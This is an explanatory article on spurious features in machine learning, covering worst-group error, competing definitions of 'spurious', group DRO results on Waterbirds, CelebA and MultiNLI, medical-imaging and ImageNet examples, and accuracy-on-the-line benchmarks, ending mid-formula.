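# Spurious features and the loss of accuracy under distribution shift

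## What is a spurious feature, and how is its harm measured?

A spurious feature is a property of the input that correlates with the correct answer in a model's training data, but not in every setting where people want to use the model. A model that relies on such a property can score very well on an ordinary test and then fail on data where the correlation does not hold. Researchers also call the problem shortcuts, dataset bias or spurious correlation, and they do not fully agree on which correlations these terms should cover.

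In the standard example, an engineer wants a classifier, a program that assigns each input one of a fixed list of labels, to label photographs as "cow" or "camel". She collects photographs, labels them correctly, and runs an algorithm that adjusts the program's parameters until it gets most of these training photographs right. Photographs tend to show cows in green pastures and camels in deserts, so the color of the ground is enough to tell the two apart in almost all of the training photographs. A classifier that uses only the color of the ground will do well on similar photographs but will label a cow on a beach as a camel.

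Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, offered the cow-and-camel classifier as a thought experiment, though later papers sometimes describe it as a result. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020), for instance, credits Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, with training such a classifier. Beery and colleagues did find evidence of the same weakness, but in other experiments. They ran photographs of cows through a commercial image tagger, which returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99 for an alpine pasture, missed the cows on a beach, and returned only "mammal" for a third picture. In their main experiment, which used automatic wildlife cameras, the classification error rose from about 19% at camera locations seen in training to 41% at new ones.

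Standard training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization (ERM). It picks the parameters $\theta$ that minimize the average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

Here $x_i$ is a photograph, $y_i$ its correct label, and $\ell$ the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Every photograph counts equally, so a rule that works for typical photographs but not unusual ones still achieves most of the possible reduction in average loss.

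Ordinary testing does not reveal this problem because researchers usually shuffle their photographs and set some aside as a test set, which then contains cows on grass in the same proportion as the training set. The problem appears under a distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data the model is later used on.

A core feature is a property of the input that determines the label, or at least predicts it in every setting of interest. In the example, this is the animal itself. A spurious feature, such as the ground under the animal, predicts the label in the training data but not in every setting of interest. The spurious attribute is the value that the spurious feature takes in a given photograph, in this case grass or sand.

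### Groups and worst-group error

Measuring the harm requires looking separately at the photographs where the correlation fails. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) does this by sorting all examples by label $y$ and spurious attribute $a$, a method that much later work adopted. Each combination $g = (y, a)$ forms a group, so two labels and two backgrounds give four groups. The correlation holds in the majority groups, cows on grass and camels on sand, and fails in the minority groups, cows on sand and camels on grass.

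The minority groups can be very small. Sagawa and colleagues made their Waterbirds dataset by combining photographs of birds with photographs of water or land, so that waterbirds mostly appeared over water and landbirds over land. Of its 4,795 training images, 56 show a waterbird on land. Their second dataset, CelebA, consists of celebrity faces. The label is hair color and the spurious attribute is gender, and 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In the third dataset, MultiNLI, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The spurious attribute is the presence of a negation word such as "never", which often accompanies a contradiction in this dataset. The three labels and two attribute values make six groups, and the smallest, entailment with a negation word, has 1,521 of the 206,175 examples.

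With groups this small, an average over the whole test set says almost nothing about them. A second paper from the same Stanford group, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, therefore scores a model $w$ by its worst-group error:

$$\operatorname{Err}_{\text{wg}}(w) = \max_{g \in \mathcal{G}}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y \mid g}\big[\ell_{0\text{-}1}(w; (x, y))\big]$$

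The loss $\ell_{0\text{-}1}$ equals 1 when the model gives the wrong label and 0 when it gives the right one, so the expectation is the share of examples in group $g$ that the model mislabels. The maximum is the largest such share across the groups. Worst-group accuracy is 100% minus this number.

A small calculation shows why the two kinds of score can differ so much. Suppose we have 1,000 photographs, half of cows and half of camels, in which background and label agree 95% of the time, and a classifier that looks only at the background. We then test the classifier on three mixes of the same four animal-background groups.

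| Group | Familiar mix | Background unrelated to label | Proportions reversed | Background-only classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 475 | 250 | 25 | always right |
| Camels on sand | 475 | 250 | 25 | always right |
| Cows on sand | 25 | 250 | 475 | always wrong |
| Camels on grass | 25 | 250 | 475 | always wrong |
| Average accuracy | 95% | 50% | 5% | |
| Worst-group accuracy | 0% | 0% | 0% | |

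The classifier is the same in all three columns. Its average accuracy changes because it equals the share of test photographs in which background and label agree. When that share is 50%, the classifier does no better than chance, and at 5% it does far worse. Its worst-group accuracy is 0% in every column, and someone with only the familiar mix could have found this out from 50 photographs.

A classifier that uses the animal's shape and gets 90% right in every group scores five points lower than the background rule on the familiar mix. An engineer who chose between the two by average accuracy on that mix would pick the background rule, which is the wrong choice unless she is sure the proportions will never change. Trained networks usually fall between these extremes. For example, in the 2019 experiments on Waterbirds, ERM reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on the worst group.

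The maximum in the formula is also justified because worst-group error is an upper bound on the average error under any group shift, meaning any shift that changes only the proportions of the groups. Suppose the test data contain the groups in shares $q_g$ that add up to 1. The average error is then $\sum_g q_g \operatorname{Err}_g$, a weighted mean of the group errors, which cannot exceed the largest of them. The average error equals the worst-group error when the test set consists entirely of the worst group.

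That guarantee does not cover cows in snow, or cows on sand that look different from the ones in the data. Someone also has to name the spurious attribute before forming the groups, so a classifier with excellent worst-group accuracy over backgrounds may still rely on fences or camera angles if nobody thought to group by those. *UNMASK* (2026) takes a step toward automating the check for text classifiers. For each candidate cue, the method collects examples that contain the cue but whose correct label differs from the one the cue suggests, and measures how often the model still predicts the suggested label. If that happens significantly more often than on examples without the cue, the method tests the cue further with altered texts.

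Short citations in this literature can easily lead to the wrong paper. "Sagawa et al." may mean either of the two papers above, and the year does not distinguish them, because the group-shift paper first circulated in 2019, appeared at a conference in 2020, and is cited under both dates. "Zhang et al. 2022" can refer to papers by two different teams. In work on group robustness it usually means *Correct-N-Contrast* (Michael Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues, 2022), which uses the cow-and-camel example with 90% of each animal on its usual ground. *Correct-N-Contrast* adopts the group definitions from the 2019 paper but assumes that the spurious attributes of the training examples have not been recorded. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Honghua Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports a related failure in logical reasoning by the language model BERT.

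### Four definitions of "spurious"

The definition above depends heavily on the phrase "every setting of interest", and other authors have tried to define spurious features without it. Their definitions agree on cows and camels but disagree on less clear-cut cases.

In statistics, a correlation between two variables is spurious when it is not causal but arises by chance or because a third variable drives both. Recent machine-learning papers still use versions of this definition. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) counts an association as spurious if it reflects no true arrow in the causal graph, a diagram whose arrows represent direct effects of one variable on another. *Probing the Probes* (2025) examines whether a feature predicts a concept without being causally necessary for it.

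*The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024; published in *Big Data & Society* in 2026) gives the example of the moon, whose phase affects both the tides and the brightness of the night. Altering the tide would not brighten the night, so the correlation between the two is spurious in the statistical sense. Yet a model that predicted tides from the brightness of the night might do reasonably well, since the moon links the two in a stable way. For someone who wants to know whether a model's accuracy will last, the causal definition wrongly suggests a problem here. It is also hard to apply, because the usual way to establish a cause is to change one variable and watch the other, and a fixed set of photographs does not allow that.

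Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious if we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. To make this testable, they require training data from several environments, such as different countries or measuring conditions. If cows stand on grass in 80% of the photographs from one country and 90% of those from another, the link between cows and grass is strong but varies, so a learner should discard it. Their method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), searches for a representation of the input for which the same classifier is the best choice in every environment.

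They also give a small numerical example. Let $X_1$ be random noise with variance $\sigma^2$, let $Y$ equal $X_1$ plus further noise of the same variance, and let $X_2$ equal $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. The task is to predict $Y$, and $\sigma^2$ is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. A regression of $Y$ on $X_1$ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both. A regression on both variables gives

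$$\hat{\alpha}_1 = \frac{1}{\sigma^2 + 1}, \qquad \hat{\alpha}_2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + 1},$$

which works out at about 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. $X_2$ is the better predictor in both, and standard training would put nearly all the weight on it. But its coefficient moves with the environment, and if something sets $X_2$ to a million, the prediction goes with it. So $X_2$ is spurious by the stability test. By the causal-graph wording in *The Trap of Trajectory* it is not, because $Y$ really does affect $X_2$. "Not a cause of the label" and "no causal link to the label" are different criteria, and papers that say "non-causal" do not always make clear which one they mean.

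The tides and the night sky pass the stability test, as they should, but the test depends on which environments are chosen. If both countries showed 90% of their cows on grass, the background would look stable. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies IRM to text, explicitly assumes that spurious correlations vary across the training environments while relevant ones stay the same. IRM can fail even when this assumption holds. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) constructs a simple setting in which IRM selects an invariant predictor that generalizes worse to new environments. Requiring stability across all conceivable distributions doesn't solve the problem of choosing environments. As Bell and Wang point out, any given correlation breaks in some of those distributions, so every correlation would count as spurious.

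**More than the task needs.** Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, tried to define the notion mathematically. They imagine an ideal distribution that mixes every label with every value of every spurious variable in equal shares, so that cows are as common on sand as on grass. Under this distribution they look for a representation $T(X)$ of the input with two properties. It should be sufficient, meaning that once $T(X)$ is known the rest of the input adds nothing to the prediction of the label. And it should be minimal, meaning that one can compute it from any other sufficient representation, so it carries no excess. Some other representation $T'(X)$ then contains spurious features if

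$$H_{\text{ideal}}\big(T'(X) \mid T(X)\big) > 0,$$

where $H$ is conditional entropy, the uncertainty about $T'(X)$ that remains for someone who already knows $T(X)$.

Their test case is a pair of sentences, "Don't worry" and "Be calm", which mean about the same thing, though only the first contains a negation. Knowing the meaning does not tell you whether a negation is present, so a representation that records negation holds information beyond the meaning, which the definition classes as spurious. That seems right for a task about meaning. The definition also covers features that do not affect the network's decisions. A network that encoded the background but ignored it in its final decision would still count as containing a spurious feature, although its accuracy would not suffer.

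The more serious difficulty is that specifying the ideal distribution requires the full list of spurious variables, "both observable and hypothetical", which a definition of "spurious" was supposed to provide. Zhou and colleagues themselves say that the ideal distribution is not accessible in practice. Their formalism can be used to derive consequences once somebody has decided what is spurious. One consequence is that, if some kinds of input are missing from the training data, a model can learn spurious features even when the correct label for each input never changes and only the mix of inputs differs from the ideal.

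Bell and Wang concluded that researchers mostly judge a correlation by what they want the model to do. Of the 287 papers they coded, 12 (4%) relied on a causal definition. The rest used looser standards, often several at once. By these standards, a correlation should generalize to unseen data (44% of papers), be relevant to the task (36%), do no harm (28%), or be one that a human would use (18%).

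Whether a feature counts as spurious depends on which labels a dataset permits. ImageNet, a large collection of labeled images, includes a photograph of a person posing with a freshly caught fish, labeled "tench". By the usual standard, only the pixels of the fish are relevant, and the angler is a spurious feature. However, the 1,000 permitted labels include "scuba diver" but not "angler" or "person". If "angler" had been on the list and the photograph had been given that label, the pixels showing the person would have been core.

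"What a human would use" is also an uncertain standard, because human perception varies across cultures and developers often want systems that outperform people. A feature can also be stable and still cause harm. Much online abuse mentions minority groups, so a mention of such a group is a stable, genuine predictor of abuse. But a classifier that uses this feature will flag innocent comments by and about the people it should protect, and most developers would want to remove the feature even if the distribution never shifted.

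Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on the model's purpose. The stability definition seems the most useful of the four for questions about accuracy, but it requires a list of the settings the model has to handle. Given that list, we can test whether a feature is stable across those settings and use the group formalism to measure how much accuracy a model loses when it isn't.

### Is every single-word correlation spurious?

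The dependence on purpose is especially awkward for language tasks. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) argues that no single feature in a language-understanding task should carry any information about the label. With two labels, this requires $p(y \mid x_i) = 0.5$ for every feature $x_i$, such as the presence of a particular word. The paper's example is the word "amazing", which appears mostly in favorable film reviews but can also follow "not" or be used sarcastically. A competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone. On this view, practically all simple correlations in a text dataset are spurious.

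They back this with a model of how such correlations arise. Imagine a person who writes or selects examples and, whenever "amazing" would come with a negative label, throws the example out with probability $r$ and draws another. The share of positive labels among examples with the word then becomes

$$p(y = 1 \mid x_i = 1) = \frac{1}{2 - r}.$$

With $r = 0$ this is 0.5, and with $r = 0.5$ it is two thirds. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't change the bias, but makes it easier to detect. If the test requires a deviation of five standard errors, a word that occurs 100 times has to reach 75% to be detected, while a word that occurs 10,000 times needs only 52.5%. Gardner and colleagues applied a test of this kind to SNLI, another dataset of sentence pairs, and found that a very large number of words exceeded the threshold, even "for", "to" and "near".

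If the definition makes nearly every word a spurious feature, it may not help identify which correlations will do damage. Gardner and colleagues concede part of this. They write that exploiting "amazing" is useful for a system that only has to sort film reviews accurately, and misleads only if the goal is a machine that understands how language expresses sentiment. They also admit in a footnote that some strong correlations are not artifacts. For example, a phrase with "of" after "have" almost never attaches to the verb, because English grammar hardly allows it. Honghua Zhang and colleagues say that whether a model should use a correlation depends on the task. They expect a model for sentiment analysis to learn that "happy" goes with positive sentiment, but think a model for logical reasoning should not use a statistical cue such as the number of rules in a problem, however well it predicts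 the answer.

The two positions are closer than they look. If a word predicts sentiment in every collection of reviews a system will ever see, it is a core feature for that system in the sense used here, because those collections are all the settings of interest. If the settings of interest also include sarcastic reviews, the same word becomes spurious. Gardner and colleagues have shown that many text datasets cannot be used to distinguish a model that works only in the narrower range of settings from one that also works in the broader range, because both can score well.

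### Irrelevant features that a model memorizes

Some authors use "spurious" in a different sense. In *How Spurious Features Are Memorized*, Bombari and Mondelli (2023) use it for features that have no correlation with the label. In their experiments, they put a border of random noise around each training image. The noise is independent of what the image shows, so it can't help the network classify new images. After training, they blank out the picture and check whether the network, given only the border, returns the label of the original image. With ten classes, guessing would be right 10% of the time, so higher accuracy means the network has memorized which border went with which label. This effect weakens as the network generalizes better.

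Such a border is called an irrelevant feature here. Grass predicts "cow" across hundreds of training photographs, so a network that relies on it will misjudge a whole group of new ones. Each noise pattern, however, appears in only one training image, and memorizing it does harm mainly when the same pattern reappears around something else. Worst-group error cannot measure this harm, because the borders all differ and so don't form groups.

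The two can occur together in one network. If a network classifies animals by background, the few cows on sand in its training set are exceptions, but a large enough network can still classify them correctly using details specific to those photographs. Sagawa and colleagues, in the 2020 paper, informally call this "memorizing" the minority examples. The training error on cows on sand falls to zero, but the network still classifies new cows on sand as camels.

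## How far does accuracy fall when the correlation breaks?

Sagawa and colleagues measured the fall in accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI in their 2019 paper on group shifts. Waterbirds is the only one of the three in which the correlation was created deliberately. The team cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a picture of an ocean, a lake or a forest. They classed seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on a water background and 95% of landbirds on a forest background.

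In the test set, half of each kind of bird appears over land and half over water, because a test set with the training proportions would have had too few waterbirds on land to measure accuracy reliably. Sagawa and colleagues calculated average accuracy by weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the training data, so the Waterbirds averages below reflect the training mix of birds and backgrounds.

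In the other two datasets, the correlation was already in the data. The sentence pairs in MultiNLI come from crowd workers, who often used a negation to produce a contradiction. A pair counts as containing a negation if its second sentence includes "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing".

The team started from networks that had already learned from other data, the image network ResNet50 and the language model BERT, and trained them further on each dataset. With standard settings, training continued until the networks fitted almost every example, which meant 300 passes through the data for Waterbirds, 50 for CelebA and 20 for MultiNLI. ERM gave these results:

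| Dataset | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy | Worst-group training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 60.0% | 100.0% |
| CelebA | 94.8% | 41.1% | 99.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.5% | 65.7% | 99.9% |

The gap between average and worst-group test accuracy is 37 percentage points on Waterbirds, 54 on CelebA and 17 on MultiNLI. The CelebA network chooses between two hair colors, and on its worst group it is less accurate than random guessing. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set, so a 40% error rate among them adds less than half a percentage point to the average error.

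Later work has supported the Waterbirds result. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, reports a worst-group accuracy of 57.3% before any correction and 85.8% after using the true group labels to rebalance the training data.

The last column of the table shows that the networks classified practically all of the minority examples correctly during training, so a failure to learn them does not explain the errors at test time. The groups differ in their generalization gap, the drop from training accuracy to test accuracy. On Waterbirds, this gap is under 3 points on average and 40 points in the worst group.

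### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, minimizes the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. Distributionally robust optimization in general minimizes the expected loss under the worst of a set of distributions that the model might encounter. If the set is very broad, the worst distribution in it may never occur, and the model can become too pessimistic. Group DRO restricts the set to mixtures of known groups. Earlier researchers had used it for shifts in label frequencies and in data sources, and Sagawa and colleagues applied it to spurious correlations in overparameterized networks, which are large enough to fit every training example.

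Write $\hat{L}_g(\theta)$ for the average training loss in group $g$, and let the weights $q_g$ be non-negative and add up to 1. The objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{q}\; \sum_{g} q_g\, \hat{L}_g(\theta).$$

The inner maximum puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss, for the same reason that worst-group error bounds the average error under any group shift. So the formula amounts to minimizing $\max_g \hat{L}_g(\theta)$. The form with weights is more convenient for an algorithm, which can adjust the weights and the model by turns:

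1. Give every group the same weight $q_g$.
2. Pick a group at random, draw a training example from it, and compute the model's loss $\ell$ on that example.
3. Multiply the group's weight by $e^{\eta_q \ell}$, where $\eta_q$ is a small step size, then rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Move the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss on this example, by a step proportional to the group's new weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell$.
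5. Return to step 2.

Suppose there are four groups, each with a weight of 0.25, $\eta_q$ is 0.1, and the model has a loss of 2 on a waterbird on land. That group's weight rises to about 0.29, and the other three fall to about 0.24. If the model keeps doing badly on waterbirds on land, their weight keeps growing, and so does the size of the parameter updates they cause. Once another group has a higher loss, the weight shifts to that group.

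In practice, Sagawa and colleagues used small batches of examples instead of single ones. An earlier algorithm for group DRO selected the group with the worst average loss at each step, which they found unstable in some settings. They proved that with their gradual updates, the distance from the optimum shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps if the loss is convex in the parameters. The proof doesn't cover the neural networks in the experiments, whose loss isn't convex, but the algorithm worked on them. It took less than 5% longer to run than ordinary training. It needs a group label for every training example, but none at test time.

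### Why a perfect fit defeats the method

Group DRO has nothing left to do once a network fits its training data perfectly. The average training loss is the sum of the group losses weighted by the groups' shares $p_g$ of the data, and no loss is negative, so

$$\hat{L}_{\text{avg}} = \sum_{g} p_g \hat{L}_g \;\geq\; p_g \hat{L}_g \quad\text{for every } g, \qquad\text{hence}\qquad \hat{L}_g \leq \frac{\hat{L}_{\text{avg}}}{p_g}.$$

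Waterbirds on land make up 56 of the 4,795 images, so $1/p_g$ is about 86 and the group's average loss can be at most about 86 times the overall average. If the overall average loss is 0.0001, the group's average loss is at most 0.0086. If the overall average is zero, the loss is zero in every group, and the network is optimal for ERM, for group DRO, and for any reweighting of the examples with positive weights.

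Sagawa and colleagues write that group DRO did not improve worst-group test accuracy under standard settings. This is true of CelebA, where group DRO and ERM both reached 41.1%, and nearly true of MultiNLI, where group DRO reached 66.4% and ERM 65.7%. On Waterbirds, however, group DRO reached 76.9% and ERM only 60.0%. Judging by the error margins for similar scores elsewhere in the paper, the limited number of test images creates an uncertainty of about two points, too little to explain a 17-point gap. Those margins don't cover variation between training runs, however.

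The exception is consistent with the argument about zero loss, which shows only that both final networks are optimal on the training data. An overparameterized network can fit that data in many ways, and the training procedure determines which one it ends up with. Group DRO gives the minority more weight while the loss is still well above zero. This plausibly led the network to a better solution on Waterbirds, but the experiment doesn't establish that, and there was no such improvement on CelebA.

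The team used two methods to keep the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, which would have left group DRO with no training errors to reduce. An $\ell_2$ penalty adds $\lambda \lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$ to the loss, which discourages large parameters. The team raised $\lambda$ from its usual value of 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. Early stopping ended training after one pass through the data for the image datasets and three for MultiNLI. The table gives worst-group accuracy, first on the training data and then on the test data.

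| Dataset and setting | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 100.0% | 60.0% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, standard | 99.9% | 41.1% | 100.0% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 40.4% | 37.8% | 93.4% | 86.7% |
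| CelebA, early stopping | 14.2% | 25.0% | 85.1% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, standard | 99.9% | 65.7% | 99.0% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 78.6% | 66.0% | 83.3% | 77.7% |

A constrained network has to get some training examples wrong, and the objective determines which ones. ERM favors errors on a small group because they hardly affect the average loss, whereas those same errors raise the group DRO objective the most. Regularization, whether by stronger penalties or the other technique, also narrows the generalization gap, so a network that does well on the minority in training now does well on it at test. Stronger penalties didn't help BERT, so the table has no row for them on MultiNLI.

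Regularization without group DRO considerably lowered worst-group accuracy on the two image datasets. Combining the two raised it, with a modest loss in average accuracy. With early stopping, group DRO averaged 93.2% on Waterbirds, 91.8% on CelebA and 81.4% on MultiNLI, one to three points below ERM with early stopping.

The early-stopped ERM network on Waterbirds failed on the worst group before it had memorized much, although a popular account blames such failures on the memorization of minority examples. After one pass through the training data, the network got only 7.1% of that group's training images right, so it can't have memorized many of them, and it got 6.7% of new images from the group right. Its average test accuracy was already 93.8%. Assuming that the worst group is waterbirds on land, the network must have got at least three quarters of the waterbirds on water right to reach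 that average. The background therefore accounted for nearly all of the difference in accuracy between the two groups of waterbirds.

Further training then raised worst-group test accuracy from 6.7% to 60.0% on Waterbirds and from 25.0% to 41.1% on CelebA, so some of what the networks learned by fitting the minority examples carried over to new ones. Memorization may be why accuracy on Waterbirds rose no further than 60.0%, but the network relied on the background from the start.

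### Small groups, other weightings and tuning

Even with a strong penalty, the generalization gap differs between groups. In the Waterbirds network with group DRO, it was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Two groups with equal training loss will then have very different test losses. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added an allowance for group size $n_g$ to each group's loss:

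$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{g}\; \left\{ \hat{L}_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}$$

They chose the constant $C$ by trial on validation data, a separate set of labeled images for comparing versions of a model. The extra term doesn't depend on $\theta$, so it would have no effect on training if the group losses were averaged. It matters here because training minimizes the maximum, and the term changes which group counts as the worst. With $C = 2$, the best value on Waterbirds, the term adds 0.27 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to the loss for the roughly 3,500 landbirds on land. Training therefore continues to favor the small group until its training loss is about 0.23 below that of the large one.

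The correction raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the gaps were more even, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%. At $C = 4$ the correction was too strong on Waterbirds, improving accuracy on the small groups but reducing it on the large ones.

A simpler alternative is to count the minority more heavily in the ordinary loss. The team did this by drawing from each group equally often, and compared the methods after tuning the penalty and stopping time for each. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 63.7% for ERM, 88.0% for reweighting and 91.4% for group DRO. On CelebA, the three figures were 47.8%, 83.3% and 88.9%. On these two image datasets, most of the improvement came from giving the minority more weight, and group DRO added a few points. On MultiNLI, however, reweighting scored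 64.8%, slightly below the 66.4% of ERM, while group DRO scored 77.7%. Equal sampling had apparently overemphasized the rare group, reaching an extremely low training loss on it while doing worse on the others.

Better weights can close the difference when the loss is convex, because some choice of weights always gives the group DRO solution. For other losses, such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues construct a case with two data points in which a compromise setting of the parameter keeps the larger of the two losses at 0.6. No weighted sum of the losses has its minimum there, and every choice of weights gives a solution where one point has a loss of 1.0.

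The method still helps when the groups are specified imprecisely. In one CelebA experiment, the team withheld gender and instead supplied the attribute "wearing lipstick" and four distractors, such as eyeglasses and smiling, which produced 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when the method was given gender and 37.8% for ERM with the same penalty.

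The Waterbirds validation set, like the test set, has balanced backgrounds, and Sagawa and colleagues warn that tuning on a skewed one would probably be noisier. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) ran into this problem. When the validation set has very few minority examples, in one case two, a long search over settings can turn up a model that gets them right by luck. Validation scores substantially overestimated test performance, and on one version of the CelebA task they led to the wrong choice of setting. Group DRO was affected too. Group DRO's best published figures therefore come from favorable conditions, in which someone has labeled the groups and has enough minority examples to check the result.

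### Hospitals and bird feeders

Medical imaging data can contain spurious correlations that nobody planted. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions to test how well pneumonia-screening networks generalize to other hospitals. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, cite it as a case in which a detector generalized badly because it had learned to identify the hospital an image came from. If pneumonia is more common at one hospital than another, knowing the hospital helps predict the diagnosis, but it doesn't help determine which patients within a hospital have pneumonia and may mislead at a new one.

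*Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, describes a similar case from 2019. A network learned to detect collapsed lungs from images in which many of the affected patients already had a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment after the diagnosis. A network that relies on the tube will miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

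*Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, a more recent study, varied the strength of such a correlation. It tested classifiers for peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries in the limbs, on images from two devices. One classifier was trained on data in which device and health status had a correlation coefficient of −0.5. If both are evenly split, guessing the diagnosis from the device alone would be right 75% of the time. This classifier did well only on test data that preserved or strengthened the link, and its performance dropped sharply otherwise. A second classifier, trained on data without the link, remained stable on all the test sets. The comparison is good evidence that the correlation caused the drop, since a general difficulty with the new data should have affected both classifiers.

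Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, blanked out the clinically relevant parts of chest X-rays and found that all their networks trained on PadChest, a large public collection, still performed above chance. The rest of the image therefore carries information about the label, but this doesn't show whether a network given the full image depends on that information, or how much accuracy it would lose on data from elsewhere. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found that ERM performed below chance when an artificial correlation in clinical data was reversed, but that correlation had been made extremely strong.

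Neuhaus and colleagues searched all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a dataset of ordinary photographs, for spurious features. They call a spurious feature "harmful" only if it is enough by itself to make a classifier output the class when the object is absent. In their main example, a bird feeder is fully visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training images, and classifiers label a photograph of a feeder with no bird as "hummingbird".

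To find such features, they used the fact that a network's score for a class $k$ is a sum of contributions,

$$f_k(x) = \sum_{l} \alpha_l^{(k)}(x) + \text{constant},$$

where each $\alpha_l^{(k)}$ measures one way in which the training images of that class differ from each other. For hummingbirds, one of the contributions tracks the presence of a feeder. Starting from a plain gray image, they altered the pixels to make a single contribution as large as possible. If the resulting picture showed mainly a feeder and the network was confident that it was a hummingbird, the feature was a suspect. A person then looked at ten contributions per class, together with the training images in which each was largest. The whole review took about 13 hours. After a second person had checked the results, 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained.

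The team confirmed examples with photographs from the web that showed the feature but not the object. Four ImageNet classifiers labeled these photographs as the missing object, although the team had searched with only one network. Sometimes the feature determined the label even when another object was present. For example, classifiers labeled bees on a feeder as hummingbirds.

Most hummingbirds in the training set have no feeder next to them, but every hummingbird feeder comes with the label "hummingbird". The correlation fails for feeders without hummingbirds, and this group, unlike its counterparts in Waterbirds, has no training examples. Group DRO can't raise the weight of an empty group. An ordinary test set won't reveal the problem either because, as Neuhaus and colleagues note, a feature of this kind need not lower test accuracy. They found vulnerabilities in 233 classes, but that count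 doesn't measure the accuracy lost in use, which for the feeder depends on how often people photograph one with no hummingbird.

### Do natural shifts reverse the correlation?

Several large benchmarks test models on data from new hospitals, places or years. Models with higher accuracy on familiar data usually have higher accuracy on the new data too, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". If spurious features did serious damage there, the models that scored best on familiar data should tend to do worse on the new data, because they would have scored well partly by exploiting such features. Methods designed to remove spurious correlations have also not consistently beaten ERM on these benchmarks. Some researchers have concluded that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice.

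One reason for the pattern is that data from a new place or year need not reverse the spurious correlations in the training data. *Spawrious* (2023) gives the example of WILDS-FMoW, a benchmark of satellite images whose test images date from several years after the training images but do not reverse those correlations. The paper also notes that Waterbirds and CelebA have the opposite limitation, because they contain spurious correlations but no new environments at test time.

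On the familiar mix of cow and camel photographs, the background rule scores 95% and the shape rule scores 90%. If the agreement between background and label falls from 95% to 92% at a new location, the background rule still scores higher, 92% to 90%, and a benchmark there would show accuracy on the line. The ranking reverses only if agreement falls below 90%. Yet even at 92%, the background rule is wrong on every photograph where the correlation fails, while the shape rule gets 90% of them right.

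In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they examined show accuracy on the line, so they consider those datasets misspecified, meaning unsuitable for testing robustness to spurious correlations. They suggest instead using data from natural interventions such as a pandemic, which change many circumstances at once.

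This reply is consistent with much of the objection. If the benchmarks don't contain a harmful change in the correlation, then ERM does lose little accuracy on them, and anyone whose future data resemble the benchmark can expect little loss on average. But the reply does mean that we can't infer from these benchmarks that ERM will lose little in other uses, such as the one with chest tubes.

The second half of the example, that a good average can coexist with failure on particular cases, is the subject of Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. For each of several benchmarks they trained hundreds or thousands of models and recorded which test images each of them classified correctly. They then searched for a subset of the test data on which the usual relation is reversed. With $s$ as the selection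 and $S$ as its intended size, the search minimizes

$$\operatorname{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{familiar}},\, \text{acc}_{\text{new}}^{\,s}\big) + \lambda\,\big(S - \lVert s \rVert_1\big)^2 .$$

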